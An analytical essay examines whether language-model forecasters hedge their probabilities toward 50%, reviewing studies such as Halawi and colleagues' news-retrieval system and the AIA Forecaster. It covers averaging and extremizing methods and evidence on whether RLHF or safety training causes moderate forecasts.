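If lack of information is the problem, giving a model the news should help. In early 2024, Halawi and colleagues built a system that does this. They first tested 14 chat models without news on 914 questions, all of which opened after the models' training data ended. Most scored around 0.25 or worse. The best, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.208, against 0.149 for the crowds on the forecasting sites.

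Their system has GPT-4 write search queries, collects articles published before the date of the simulated forecast, and discards the irrelevant ones. GPT-3.5 summarises the rest, and the 15 most relevant summaries go into the prompt. GPT-4 then lists reasons for and against, gives an initial probability, checks whether it is overconfident or underconfident, and gives a final answer. The system does this with three different prompts and gets three more forecasts from a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had trained further on successful forecasts. It combines all six with a kind of trimmed mean that gives less weight to the forecast furthest from the median.

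The system's Brier score on the 914 questions was 0.179, much closer to the crowd's 0.149. News accounted for most of the improvement. With the extra training removed, the system scored 0.186 with articles and 0.206 without them. Missing information therefore caused much of the error in the bare forecasts.

Halawi and colleagues examined their system's strengths and weaknesses on a separate validation set of 840 older questions. Where the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the system did better than the crowd, with a Brier score of 0.199 against 0.246 (lower is better). Where the crowd was nearly certain, the system did worse, and it rarely gave low probabilities. They suggested that safety training had made the model hedge.

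This pattern is weaker evidence of hedging than it seems, because a forecaster who knows less than the crowd would show it too. On questions where a calibrated crowd says between 30% and 70%, its average Brier score can't be better than 0.21, so any rival with some information of its own has a good chance of beating it. When the crowd correctly says 3%, a forecaster who hasn't found the decisive article and honestly says 20% will lose.

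The system's advantage on uncertain questions also nearly disappeared on the test set, where it scored 0.238 and the crowd scored 0.240. Those questions made up about half of the forecasts. The whole-set averages imply that on the other half the system scored roughly 0.12 and the crowd about 0.05. Nearly all of the crowd's lead therefore came from questions where the crowd was fairly confident.

One sentence in the February 2024 version is weaker evidence of hedging than it looks, because it doesn't give the baseline for its accuracy figure. On questions where the crowd was within five points of 0% or 100%, Halawi and colleagues reported that the system had "7% higher accuracy" but a Brier score worse by 0.04. Accuracy here means how often a forecast is on the right side of 50%. If the system picked the right side more often than the crowd but still scored worse, its forecasts must have been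 too moderate. But the baseline can hardly be the crowd, because a calibrated crowd that close to certainty is right at least 95% of the time, which leaves no room for a seven-point improvement. Halawi and colleagues omitted the sentence from the version they published at the NeurIPS conference later that year, where they wrote only that the weakness is "possibly due to" hedging.

The Brier gap of 0.04 is easier to interpret. For events that never happen, a forecaster who says 20% scores 0.04, while one who says 2% scores almost zero. Those two forecasts are far apart in log-odds. The gap is consistent with a system that avoids low probabilities, but it doesn't show whether the system had the evidence to go lower.

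### Underconfident, but hard to correct

Calibration should help distinguish hedging from lack of information, but the results from Halawi and colleagues seem to conflict. On the validation set, most of their system's calibration error was underconfidence. Events with forecasts near 0 happened less often than forecast, and events with forecasts near 1 happened more often. Yet they tried two standard corrections that should have fixed hedging, and neither improved the system's performance. Binning replaces each forecast with the observed frequency for its group, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases from forecasts to frequencies.

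The most likely explanation is that the underconfidence was real but small. Suppose events that the system puts at 10% happen 5% of the time. Correcting such a forecast improves its expected Brier score by 0.0025. If one forecast in ten has this problem, the average score improves by 0.00025, which is too small to detect because the standard error of the system's score was about 0.003.

Corrections also introduce errors. If a correction relies on 20 past forecasts of 10%, the frequency among those 20 events will differ from the true rate by chance, and using it as the new forecast adds an average error of 0.0024, which cancels the gain from the correction. Binning and isotonic regression are especially prone to this error because they estimate many separate values. Stretching all the forecasts by a single factor is less prone to it, but the researchers told a reader that they hadn't tried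 it.

Relabelling the system's forecasts did not improve its Brier score. If the system had hedged as heavily as Ben on every question, relabelling would have improved the score by about 0.04, more than the whole gap between the system and the crowd. Most of that gap must therefore have come from lower resolution, meaning that the system was worse than the crowd at telling which events would happen.

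A model can still hedge in a way that calibration can't detect. In an online exchange with readers, the researchers said that their models avoided values below about 5% even when the evidence supported them, and that this doesn't necessarily harm calibration. They are right about calibration, because if the system gave 8% both to events that its articles had all but ruled out and to events that had a real chance, its 8% forecasts could be perfectly calibrated. But the calibration plot therefore can't confirm that the evidence supported lower values, and that claim rests on reading the articles and the model's reasoning.

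The paper's calibration figures don't help distinguish hedging from lack of information. It describes both the system and the crowd as well calibrated, but reports root mean square calibration errors of 0.42 for the system and 0.38 for the crowd. An error of 0.42 would ordinarily mean that stated probabilities typically missed the observed frequencies by 42 percentage points. The reported figures are close to 0.423 and 0.386, the square roots of the two Brier scores, so they probably measure the error of individual forecasts instead of calibration.

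There is also some evidence that the models were originally overconfident. In the conference version of their paper, Halawi and colleagues list overconfidence among the problems they noticed in the bare models' answers, and they added a prompt that makes GPT-4 reconsider its confidence partly in response. That prompt may partly explain why the finished system's forecasts are moderate.

### Other explanations for the missing low probabilities

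Readers of the paper suggested two explanations besides hedging. One reader thought the trimmed mean was at least partly responsible, since averaging pulls forecasts toward the middle, and asked whether the researchers had tried extremizing instead. This explanation fits the underconfidence at both ends of the scale, and would mean that the individual forecasts could have been more extreme than the system's final answer.

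Another reader attributed the hedging to poor reasoning about dates. The paper's main example was a question about the US politician Kevin McCarthy. The reader wasn't sure of the cutoff date, but thought the system had information from 30 November and was answering a question about what would happen by 30 November, so it should have been confident. The researchers agreed that this was a good point, and added that they had picked the examples by hand and that nobody should draw strong conclusions from them.

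A forecast of whether something will happen by a deadline can look hedged because the system didn't account for the time that had passed. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening during a 70-day period and is equally likely to happen on any day. If it hasn't happened after 63 days, the chance that it will happen in the final week is only about 4%. If a system finds no recent news and leaves its forecast at 30%, the forecast will be closer to 50% than the evidence supports, and its expected Brier score will be worse by 0.07. This error reflects neither caution nor a lack of information, since the dates were in the prompt.

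Trouble with dates could also explain why the system improved more slowly than the crowd as questions approached their end. Halawi and colleagues simulated forecasts on up to five dates per question. For a 70-day question, these fall on about days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69. On the validation set, the system beat the crowd on the first three dates and lost on the last two. (On the test set, the crowd led even on the early dates, scoring 0.162 to the system's 0.186.) Many questions resolve early because the event has happened, so they drop out of the later dates. The remaining questions are increasingly likely to resolve No, so a forecaster should usually lower its probabilities even when there is no news. But trouble with dates can't be the full explanation, since it doesn't obviously account for the underconfidence near 100%.

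The way the researchers selected training examples may also have discouraged low probabilities. They generated 73,632 forecasts with reasoning and kept those that scored better than the crowd and were within 15 percentage points of it. If the crowd's forecast is 3% and the model's is 8%, the example is kept only if the event happens, because otherwise the crowd scores better. Among questions where the crowd was confident, the kept examples would therefore include too many surprises and would teach the model that 3% was too low. How much this mattered is unknown, but three of the system's six forecasts came from the model trained this way.

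### Do forecasts move enough when news arrives?

Comparing a model's forecasts before and after it reads a piece of news is a more direct test. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, did this with 1,613 pairs of Metaculus questions and news items. They looked for moments when someone had commented on a question, found a related article from the week before, and measured how far the crowd's forecast had moved. Then they asked models for forecasts with and without the article.

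The researchers judged changes in the models' forecasts against changes in the crowd's forecast instead of the final outcome. This makes sense for a single piece of news, because an article can be good evidence for an event that never happens. They concluded that models' forecasts often move in the right direction but not nearly far enough.

The study's figures only partly support either half of that conclusion. The best model agreed with the crowd on whether a forecast should go up, go down or stay the same only 35% of the time. Models did better when the researchers asked only for the direction, not a probability, but the best still reached only 49%. In that version the larger models often said that the forecast should stay the same, which looks like under-reaction.

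The size of the movements is harder to judge because the models had to answer on a scale from 1 to 10. The paper's example of a sensible update, from 60% to 65%, is too small for that scale, so a model whose estimate rose by five points had to report either no change or a change of about ten. The paper also converts the human forecasts, using a formula that turns a crowd forecast of 100% into 73%. The crowd may have moved for reasons other than the matched article.

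The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and none was close to the best systems of 2025. Versions trained to reason agreed with the crowd's direction more often than their ordinary counterparts, by 34% to 22% for the 8-billion-parameter pair. But the larger reasoning models did worse when given all the news so far instead of only the latest item, more often predicting a change when the crowd had not moved. That is a sign of confusion more than of caution, and applying the same stretch to every forecast would amplify the mistakes.

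Models can overreact to news as well. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that adding recent news sometimes improved forecasts and sometimes made them worse. The causes of the worse forecasts included giving too much weight to rumours and the latest events, and losing track of how the question defined its terms. The same kind of model can also hold back when there is no news. One sample answer in the appendix says that the absence of recent news should increase confidence, but remains "cautious due to the unpredictable nature of corporate leadership dynamics".

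Stronger models seem to lag behind markets as a question nears its outcome. Yang and colleagues found this in a live test on 1,367 prediction-market events, where the models took in information more slowly than the markets did. All the models received the same news, gathered by GPT-4o, so a weak search could have left them all less informed than traders following events live. But they also received recent market prices, which reflect much of what traders know. A model that is given a price of 97 cents and forecasts 85% has the traders' conclusion, even if it lacks their reasons. Unless its input gives some reason to doubt the price, lack of information is a poor explanation for the gap.

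## Averaging, extremizing and the AIA Forecaster

Many forecasting systems ask a model the same question several times and average the answers. Halawi and colleagues' system combined six forecasts, and one reader suspected that averaging had kept the results away from 0% and 100%. This is plausible, because an average can be underconfident even when none of the individual forecasts is hedged.

Averaging is still worth doing, because an average forecast never gets a worse Brier score than its members get on average. Suppose one run of a model says 90%, another says 50%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13, but the average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The difference of 0.04 is the square of 0.2, each run's distance from the average forecast. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the general rule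 that the Brier score of an average forecast equals the average score of its members minus their mean squared distance from that forecast.

### Two reasons averages look hedged

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) first discusses how the probability scale is compressed near its ends. Suppose the evidence supports 95%, but one run is too high by 1.5 in log-odds and another is too low by the same amount, giving forecasts of 98.8% and 80.9%. The upward error adds less than four percentage points because there is so little room above 95%, while the downward error subtracts about fourteen. The two forecasts average 89.9%, even though neither run was biased toward 50%.

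At 50%, the same errors produce forecasts of 81.8% and 18.2%, which still average 50%. At 70%, they produce 91.3% and 34.2%, which average 62.8%. The effect also depends heavily on the size of the errors. If the two runs miss 95% by only 0.5 in log-odds, one above and one below, they average 94.5%.

Taking the median of many runs avoids this problem because errors in both directions are equally common, so the middle run stays near 95%. Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities arguably avoids it too.

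Neither remedy helps with the other effect, which comes from forecasters holding different evidence. Suppose two people start from even odds, and each has one independent clue that is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Both correctly say 80%, so the average, the median and the average log-odds all give 80%. Someone with both clues would give odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%. Each forecaster stays closer to 50% to allow for what they don't know, and averaging keeps that full allowance even though the other forecaster knows part of it.

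If these two people forecast many events, half of which happen, they agree 68% of the time. When both say 80%, the event happens 94% of the time, and when both say 20%, it happens 6% of the time. The calibration plot of their average is steeper than the diagonal, like a hedging forecaster's. Each person's Brier score is 0.16 and their average's is 0.131, but stretching the average by doubling its log-odds improves its score to 0.118. Two of the tests for hedging, calibration and stretching, would therefore wrongly indicate hedging here.

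Extremizing an average isn't always right, though. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, accept that averages tend to be underconfident, but ask when an average should move toward the middle instead. An obvious case is a group whose members are all badly overconfident.

### Ten runs of one model

Ten people who follow an election may have read different polls and talked to different voters. Ten runs of one model share the same training data, and if the system gives them all the same articles, they share that evidence too. Their forecasts differ mainly because the model picks its words partly at random. If all ten runs produce 80% because of the same clue, the right answer is 80%, and extremizing would make it worse.

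A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra forecasts. If the errors of n forecasts have a correlation of r with each other, the forecasts are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of ten runs with a correlation of 0.9, which are worth about 1.1 independent runs. In a simple model with bell-shaped errors and honest, equally well-informed forecasters who start from even odds, the formula also gives the right slope for extremizing their average log-odds. For the two people with separate clues, r is zero and the slope is 2, which turns 80% into 94%. For the ten runs, a slope of 1.1 turns 80% into only 82%.

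Even different models make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while the correlation within human crowds is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Part of any such correlation comes from the events themselves, because a surprising outcome makes everyone wrong in the same direction. Still, Aitchison and colleagues found that the leading models' forecasts were closely correlated. When they tried every allowed way of dividing five forecasts among five models, the best team used four of them.

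People show a milder version of the same problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites earlier psychological research which found that averaging one person's repeated estimates helps less than averaging estimates from different people.

Repeated runs can still find different evidence if each one does its own searching. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, follows five runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro on a single question. All five started at 50%, but their forecasts soon diverged because their different search queries turned up different evidence. The forecasts had an unusually large standard deviation of 20 percentage points. On prediction-market questions, the average was about nine points. It fell to three when the model kept a running summary of its evidence, although those runs had also seen the market price,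 which would have brought their forecasts closer together.

### Stretching the log-odds

The usual correction for an average that is too moderate is

new log-odds = slope × old log-odds.

A slope above 1 extremizes the forecast. In machine learning this is a form of Platt scaling, in which researchers fit the slope to past outcomes and often add a constant that moves every forecast toward Yes or toward No. Researchers who study crowds of human forecasters use what looks like a different formula. With a as the slope, it turns a forecast p into

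pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

Alur and colleagues show that this is the same operation. The formula raises the odds, p/(1 − p), to the power a, which multiplies their logarithm by a.

The corrected forecast depends on which average is stretched. Log-odds extremizing averages the members' log-odds and then stretches the result, while Alur and colleagues stretch the ordinary average of the probabilities. For the runs at 98.8% and 80.9%, a slope of 1.73 gives 99.4% with the first method and 97.8% with the second.

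Alur and colleagues' slope, the square root of 3 (about 1.73), comes from Neyman and Roughgarden's *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), which studies how to combine forecasts without knowing how much the forecasters' information overlaps. In one example, a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely at first. Two people each see one flip land heads, and each now puts the chance of heads at two-thirds. If they saw different flips, the correct combined estimate is three-quarters, which is one and a half times as far from the initial one-half as their average is. If they saw the same flip, two-thirds is already correct.

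Someone who can't tell which case applies needs a compromise. Neyman and Roughgarden looked for the extremizing factor that gives the best worst-case result, assuming that additional forecasters bring diminishing amounts of new information. This factor is 1.29 for two forecasters and about 1.62 for ten, and it approaches the square root of 3 as the number of forecasters grows.

The theory behind this factor does not strictly justify applying it to the log-odds of ten model runs. For ten forecasters, the theory recommends a factor of 1.62. It also covers estimates of quantities, such as next year's economic growth, and moves their average away from what people expected beforehand. Alur and colleagues' correction moves probabilities away from 50%, which is a poor starting point if most events don't happen. Suppose 36% of the questions in a set resolve Yes, and ten runs that have found no useful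 evidence all give 36%. The correction lowers this to 27% without any new evidence.

Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, applied the factor to log-odds anyway, using 899 resolved Metaculus questions. This improved the Brier score of the average log-odds from 0.130 to 0.126 and the log score from 0.410 to 0.393. With more weight on recent forecasts, stretching forecasts away from 50% gave a Brier score of 0.111. Stretching them away from 36%, the share of these questions that resolved Yes, gave 0.106, but Sevilla knew that share only in hindsight.

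Neyman commented under Sevilla's post that 1.73 is the best choice against the worst case, and that forecasters who agree closely probably need less extremizing because they have more information in common. Runs of a single model often agree closely, so the theory only weakly justifies using 1.73 on them.

This slope turns 60% into 67%, 70% into 81% and 85% into 95%. This correction is far too small to undo the hedging in Alur and colleagues' own illustration, where a true probability of 85% became a forecast of 60%. Turning 60% back into 85% would take a slope of about 4.3, which would also turn 70% into 97% and 80% into 99.7%.

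### The correction in the AIA Forecaster

The AIA Forecaster, which Bridgewater described in November 2025, runs o3 ten times on each question. Each run does its own searches and gives a probability. Another language model call, the supervisor, then looks for disagreements between the runs and searches for facts that could settle them. The system replaces the simple average of the ten probabilities with the supervisor's forecast only when the supervisor reports high confidence in the change. Finally, the system multiplies the log-odds of the resulting forecast by the square root of 3.

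Alur and colleagues tested several corrections on 498 questions from ForecastBench. In some versions they fixed the slope in advance. In others they fitted the correction to outcomes, using either the rest of the 498 questions or the older benchmark from Halawi and colleagues. The table gives the Brier scores.

| Correction | Fixed in advance | Fitted on the other ForecastBench questions | Fitted on the older benchmark |
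|---|---|---|---|
| None (simple average) | 0.1140 | | |
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Log-odds extremizing | 0.1085 | | |
| Isotonic regression | | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The fixed slope improved the Brier score by 0.0064, or nearly 6%. Alur and colleagues can't have tuned the slope to these questions, because it came from a theory about a different problem. Fitting it to the other ForecastBench questions gave almost no further improvement.

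The table may overstate the correction's effect. The complete system also scored 0.1076, and it includes the supervisor, which alone lowered the score to 0.1125. Log-odds extremizing is a cleaner test because it works directly on the ten runs, without the supervisor, and it still improved the score by 0.0055.

Platt scaling fitted on the older benchmark gave only a little more than half the improvement of the fixed slope. The best correction evidently differs between sets of questions. The older questions may also be a poor guide because o3 could have learned some of the answers in training. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports that Platt scaling even worsened the Brier score of a different system, a GPT-5.1 forecaster.

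Alur and colleagues, who think the hedging probably comes from RLHF, also tried to reduce it by changing the prompt. They found this largely ineffective and less reliable than a statistical correction. They report this in a footnote without scores, so it is weak evidence about whether a better prompt could work.

Stretching makes a forecast worse whenever it was on the wrong side of 50%. A forecast of 40% falls to 33%, and if the event then happens, its Brier score rises from 0.36 to 0.45. If the event doesn't happen, the score improves from 0.16 to 0.11. The change improves the average score only if events with a forecast of 40% happen less than about 37% of the time, the midpoint between the old and new forecasts. Likewise, raising 70% to 81% improves the average score only if those events happen more than about 76% of the time.

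Extremizing hardly moves forecasts very close to 50%. The report illustrates the gains with a forecast that goes from 0.497 to 0.381, but a slope of 1.73 would move 0.497 only to 0.495.

### Superforecasters benefit from stretching too

It is tempting to conclude that o3 hedges because extremizing helped. But extremizing also helps human superforecasters, who have never been through RLHF.

ForecastBench has forecasts from an average of eight superforecasters per question, and their median scored 0.1110 on the 498 questions. The simple average of the o3 runs was slightly behind at 0.1140, and the complete system was slightly ahead at 0.1076. The system's lead over the superforecasters is small enough to be luck (p = 0.15). On 76 questions from prediction markets, the superforecasters were slightly ahead, scoring 0.0740 to the system's 0.0753.

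To make the comparison fair, Alur and colleagues also extremized the superforecasters' median, and the best slope was 1.72. The system with its fixed slope still scored better, but the human result matters more for the question of hedging. Superforecasters don't go through RLHF, so a slope above 1 doesn't prove that RLHF has damaged a model's forecasts.

For the humans, a more natural explanation is that they had different evidence. A median avoids the compression at the ends of the scale, but it doesn't combine what eight people separately found out. Some of the superforecasters may also have been too cautious, and the slope doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Slopes above 1 are common for human crowds. Satopää et al. (2014) developed a method for extremizing average log-odds, and their best slopes for forecasts of geopolitical events ranged from about 1.2 to 3.9.

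*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) fits the same kind of slope to prediction market prices and interprets a value above 1 as compression toward 50%, provided the constant is close to zero. The slope does not show what caused the compression.

o3 may still be hedging, because averaging seems too weak to explain the AIA Forecaster's best slope of 2.27. That is well above the superforecasters' 1.72, although ten runs of one model should need less extremizing than eight people's forecasts. Both slopes are somewhat uncertain because Alur and colleagues chose them in hindsight, using the same 498 questions.

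Compression at the ends of the scale does not seem to have mattered much. If it had, the median of the ten runs should have clearly beaten their mean, but the median scored 0.1138 and the mean 0.1140. The difference was much larger for the general public's forecasts, whose median scored 0.1450 and mean 0.1586. The comparison of the ten runs isn't decisive, since a median of ten is also a little noisier than a mean, which could hide a small benefit from using the median.

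The runs also seem to have disagreed too little for averaging to require a slope near 2. A single run scored 0.1182, which is 0.0042 worse than the average of ten. By the rule for averages, 0.0042 is also the mean squared distance between the runs and their average, so a typical run was six or seven percentage points away from it. Runs at 95% and 80.5%, for example, are about that far from their average of 88%. Averaging their log-odds instead gives 90%, and a slope of 1.1 would be enough to move 88% to 90%. The runs surely disagreed more on some questions than on others, but they would have to disagree much more on most questions to require a slope near 2.

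Differences in evidence between runs don't seem to explain the slope either. Averaging the forecasts of the two people with separate clues improved their Brier score by 18%, while averaging ten runs of o3 improved its score by less than 4%. Under the simple formula for correlated errors, ten runs that didn't hedge would need an error correlation below 0.4 to justify a slope of 2.27. Runs with that much separate evidence should produce forecasts that differ far more than these did.

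The most likely explanation is that o3's individual forecasts were already too moderate on these questions. A general lean toward Yes or No fits less well, because the correction helped with forecasts between 20% and 40% as well as those between 60% and 80%. This argument is indirect, since it relies on average scores and a simplified model of how the runs' errors are related. It also doesn't show whether the moderate forecasts came from caution or from some other mistake, such as misjudging how much time was left before a deadline.

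A more direct test would be to fit a slope to single runs, which involve no averaging. Alur and colleagues fitted slopes only to combined forecasts. Random errors make single forecasts too extreme on average, which pushes their best slope below 1. If single runs of o3 still needed a slope well above 1, averaging could not be the reason.

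## Whether safety training causes the hedging

If o3's individual forecasts were already too moderate, as the AIA Forecaster's results suggest, something other than averaging must have made them so. Safety training is usually suspected. According to this argument, post-training (every stage after pretraining) rewards cautious and inoffensive answers. This caution then supposedly carries over from the model's wording to the probabilities it states, so its forecasts end up closer to 50% than its evidence supports.

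Any of these steps could be wrong. The people who rate answers may not like caution, and a model can write cautiously while giving extreme probabilities. Moderate forecasts can also have causes unrelated to safety.

### The original evidence

Halawi and colleagues hypothesised in 2024 that safety training causes the hedging, and illustrated this with one sample answer. The question was whether Kevin McCarthy, who had recently lost his post as Speaker of the US House, would resign from the House by 30 November 2023. The model had articles from 30 November saying he hadn't announced anything. The crowd's forecast had fallen to 1% that day, but the model answered 20%.

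The answer is weak evidence about safety training, although it does look like hedging. It came from the version of GPT-4 that the researchers had trained further on selected forecasts, which they had deliberately made more moderate. They worried that selecting forecasts that beat the crowd would make the model overconfident, so they averaged each one with the crowd's forecast. Each selected forecast was closer to the outcome than the crowd's, so averaging moved it away from the outcome. If the model had forecast 6%, the crowd had forecast 20% and the event didn't happen, the researchers trained the model to forecast 13%.

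The answer's wording also resembles the researchers' prompt. Just before settling on 20%, the model wrote that its probability "should not be excessively confident in either direction". The main prompt behind the training examples includes the question of whether the probability is "excessively confident or not confident enough". The retrained model didn't receive that prompt when it answered, but it had learned from answers that followed it.

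In 2025, Alur and colleagues wrote that hedging was "likely stemming from" RLHF, and cited a general survey of the method. Their two sample answers, about corporate bonds and a swimming record, show o3's reasoning but not what caused it to hedge.

Neither team compared a model before and after the training it blamed for the hedging. Halawi and colleagues use "base model" to mean GPT-4 without their own extra training, although the term usually means a model that has had only pretraining. All 14 models in their first test had already been instruction-tuned.

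The two teams also attribute the hedging to different causes. RLHF rewards helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so it could cause hedging even if harmlessness training didn't. o3 also went through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which is another possible cause. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that right-or-wrong rewards don't distinguish confident errors from cautious guesses, so such training can worsen calibration even as accuracy improves.

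### What raters reward

The most direct evidence suggests that raters do not reward caution. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied how models express confidence in words. They tested nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families on 284 multiple-choice exam questions, using 49 different instructions, most of which asked the model to express how certain it was. About 20% of the answers contained confident phrases like "I'm certain", and 14% contained hedges like "maybe". Only 53% of the confident answers were correct.

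To find out where the confidence came from, they compared models from different stages of training. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, models without RLHF used more hedges than confident phrases, while models with RLHF generally did the reverse. (The smallest Llama 2 chat model was an exception.)

They also had an open-source reward model, which stands in for human raters during RLHF, score different openings to an answer about a country's capital. Plain openings like "It's" averaged 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the human preference data used to train the reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters seem to dislike hedges more than they like displays of confidence.

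Some of this dislike may be a preference for correct answers. In the exam experiment, only 32% of the hedged answers were correct, so a rater who wanted correct answers would often reject hedged ones even if they didn't mind the hedging. The reward model was given only openings, with no answer to check, but it could have learned from its training data that hedged answers tend to be worse.

Raters may not treat forecasts the same way. They can look up the capital of Mauritania but not whether a ceasefire will hold, and they might well prefer a cautious forecast of 65% to a confident one of 97%. The preference data also mix several kinds of comparison, and only one of the four datasets was even partly about harmlessness. The results are therefore evidence against the general claim that RLHF rewards caution, but they don't establish how harmlessness training affects forecasts.

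Developers have another reason to reward confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model that always guesses will therefore score at least as well as one that sometimes answers "I don't know".

### From cautious words to cautious numbers

Numerical confidence also seems to rise after RLHF, at least when models answer ordinary questions. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compared models before and after RLHF. Both versions had been through instruction tuning, so the comparison isolates the effect of RLHF more cleanly than most. The models answered questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. Confidence scores varied widely before RLHF and were mostly high afterward.

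Those scores measure a model's confidence in its own answers, which may be a special case. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites work showing that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it. A model forecasting whether a bill will pass isn't judging an answer it has already given, so this source of overconfidence may not affect forecasts.

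Some evidence also suggests that caution in advice doesn't carry over to probabilities. In a pilot reported in *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026), seven models rated how strongly they would recommend acting or holding back in ten scenarios. Six leaned toward holding back, including several whose probabilities leaned toward optimism. Llama 3.3 70B leaned toward inaction by about 70 points on the study's scale, but its probabilities leaned toward good outcomes by 13. Ten scenarios are few, and reluctance to recommend something isn't the same as a pull toward 50%. Still, if post-training produced one general habit of caution, it would probably appear in the probabilities as well as the advice.

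### Risk scores before and after post-training

Exam questions have one right answer, so a perfect model should be certain. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) came closer to forecasting by using questions whose answers stay uncertain. They described real people from a 2018 US census survey with ten facts, such as age and place of birth, and asked models whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. People who fit the same description can have different incomes, so the right answer is a probability. The main test covered 160,000 people and 17 models, including eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned versions.

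The researchers obtained probabilities in two ways. In one, they asked the model to choose between options A and B and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter as its next word. In the other, they asked the model to write the probability as a number.

With the letters, the base models were underconfident, and their probabilities clustered around 50%. The instruction-tuned versions were overconfident and often gave probabilities near 0% or 100%. On average, the base version of Llama 3 70B was 7 percentage points less confident than its accuracy justified, and the tuned version was 22 points too confident. Both versions ranked people by their chance of a high income equally well, so the tuned version had no extra information to justify its confidence. Its Brier score was 0.27, which is worse than the base version's 0.20 and the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%.

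The tuned models' extreme answers didn't depend on having much evidence. The researchers first gave the base and tuned versions of Mixtral 8x7B only each person's race and place of birth, then added more facts two at a time. The spread of the base version's probabilities stayed between 0.02 and 0.06, while the tuned version's ranged from 0.16 to 0.41.

This result is hard to reconcile with the safety explanation for two reasons. First, post-training made the probabilities more extreme. Second, the underconfident models had received no safety training, so a model can give probabilities that are too moderate after pretraining alone.

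In the written numbers, by contrast, the base models were more overconfident than the tuned models, which were about neutral on average. Post-training therefore made the written probabilities less confident, as the safety explanation predicts, but didn't push them into underconfidence. The tuned models also weren't consistently better calibrated. On the income questions, the tuned version had the lower calibration error in only four of the eight pairs.

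The way of asking can matter as much as the training. GPT-4o mini had a calibration error of 0.24 with the letters but only 0.05 with written numbers. Forecasting studies nearly always use written numbers, so those results are more relevant to hedging. But the models were asked about someone's income last year, not a future event. The tuned models had also been through instruction tuning and usually other post-training, so the comparison can't show what harmlessness training did on its own.

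### Optimism and pessimism

*OptimismBench* tests whether models favour good outcomes over bad ones. For each of 60 invented scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked models for the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure, both as written numbers from 0 to 100. The two answers should add up to 100. In one example, GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of failing. The total is 92, which counts as a pessimistic lean of 8 points. A total above 100 counts as optimistic.

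Fourteen of the 16 chat models in the main test leaned toward optimism. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which leaned toward pessimism by 5.1 and 7.7 points.

The researchers also compared 11 base models with their chat versions. Post-training moved all five Qwen models toward pessimism, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and all four Llama models toward optimism, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. A small Gemma model moved 53.5 points toward optimism. A Mistral model moved 2.8 points toward pessimism, but only 11% of its base version's answers were usable.

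None of this measures hedging directly. Lean doesn't distinguish a model that answers 50 to everything from one that correctly answers 90 and 10, because neither has any. The scenarios are also deliberately ambiguous and have no outcomes, so nobody can check whether an answer was too moderate. The prompt includes instructions not to hedge, and the main analysis leaves out answers of exactly 50, which may include the most hedged ones and made up 2% to 30% of answers, depending on the model.

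The results do count against the simplest version of the safety explanation. The lean is the sum of two distances from 50, one for each answer:

lean = (success − 50) + (failure − 50).

If post-training just pulled every answer toward 50 by the same proportion, the lean would shrink by that proportion and never change direction. Only four of the 11 pairs roughly fit this pattern. In the other seven, the lean grew or switched between optimism and pessimism. Post-training might still pull answers toward 50, but it clearly also changes probabilities in other ways, and its effects differ between model families. General claims about what "RLHF" does to forecasts are therefore probably too broad.

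### Other possible causes

A model could have learned to hedge from the human forecasts in its training text. If people usually write 90% or 95% when they are almost sure, a model that imitates them will do the same. Even superforecasters' combined forecasts improved when they were extremized (moved closer to 0 or 1). But people don't always avoid the ends of the scale. Many forecasts in the Good Judgment Project were exactly 0 or 1. And the base models in the census experiment, which should imitate their training text most closely, were overconfident when they wrote numbers.

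Models might also be imitating the careful prose of analysts, who often list arguments on both sides and avoid a firm conclusion. The McCarthy answer gives four reasons why McCarthy might not resign and three why they might, although by the last day the lack of an announcement mattered most. A long list of considerations can make a nearly settled question look open. The prompts behind the training examples encouraged such lists by asking for reasons on both sides. If imitation is the cause, models should hedge less when they give only a number than when they write out the arguments first.

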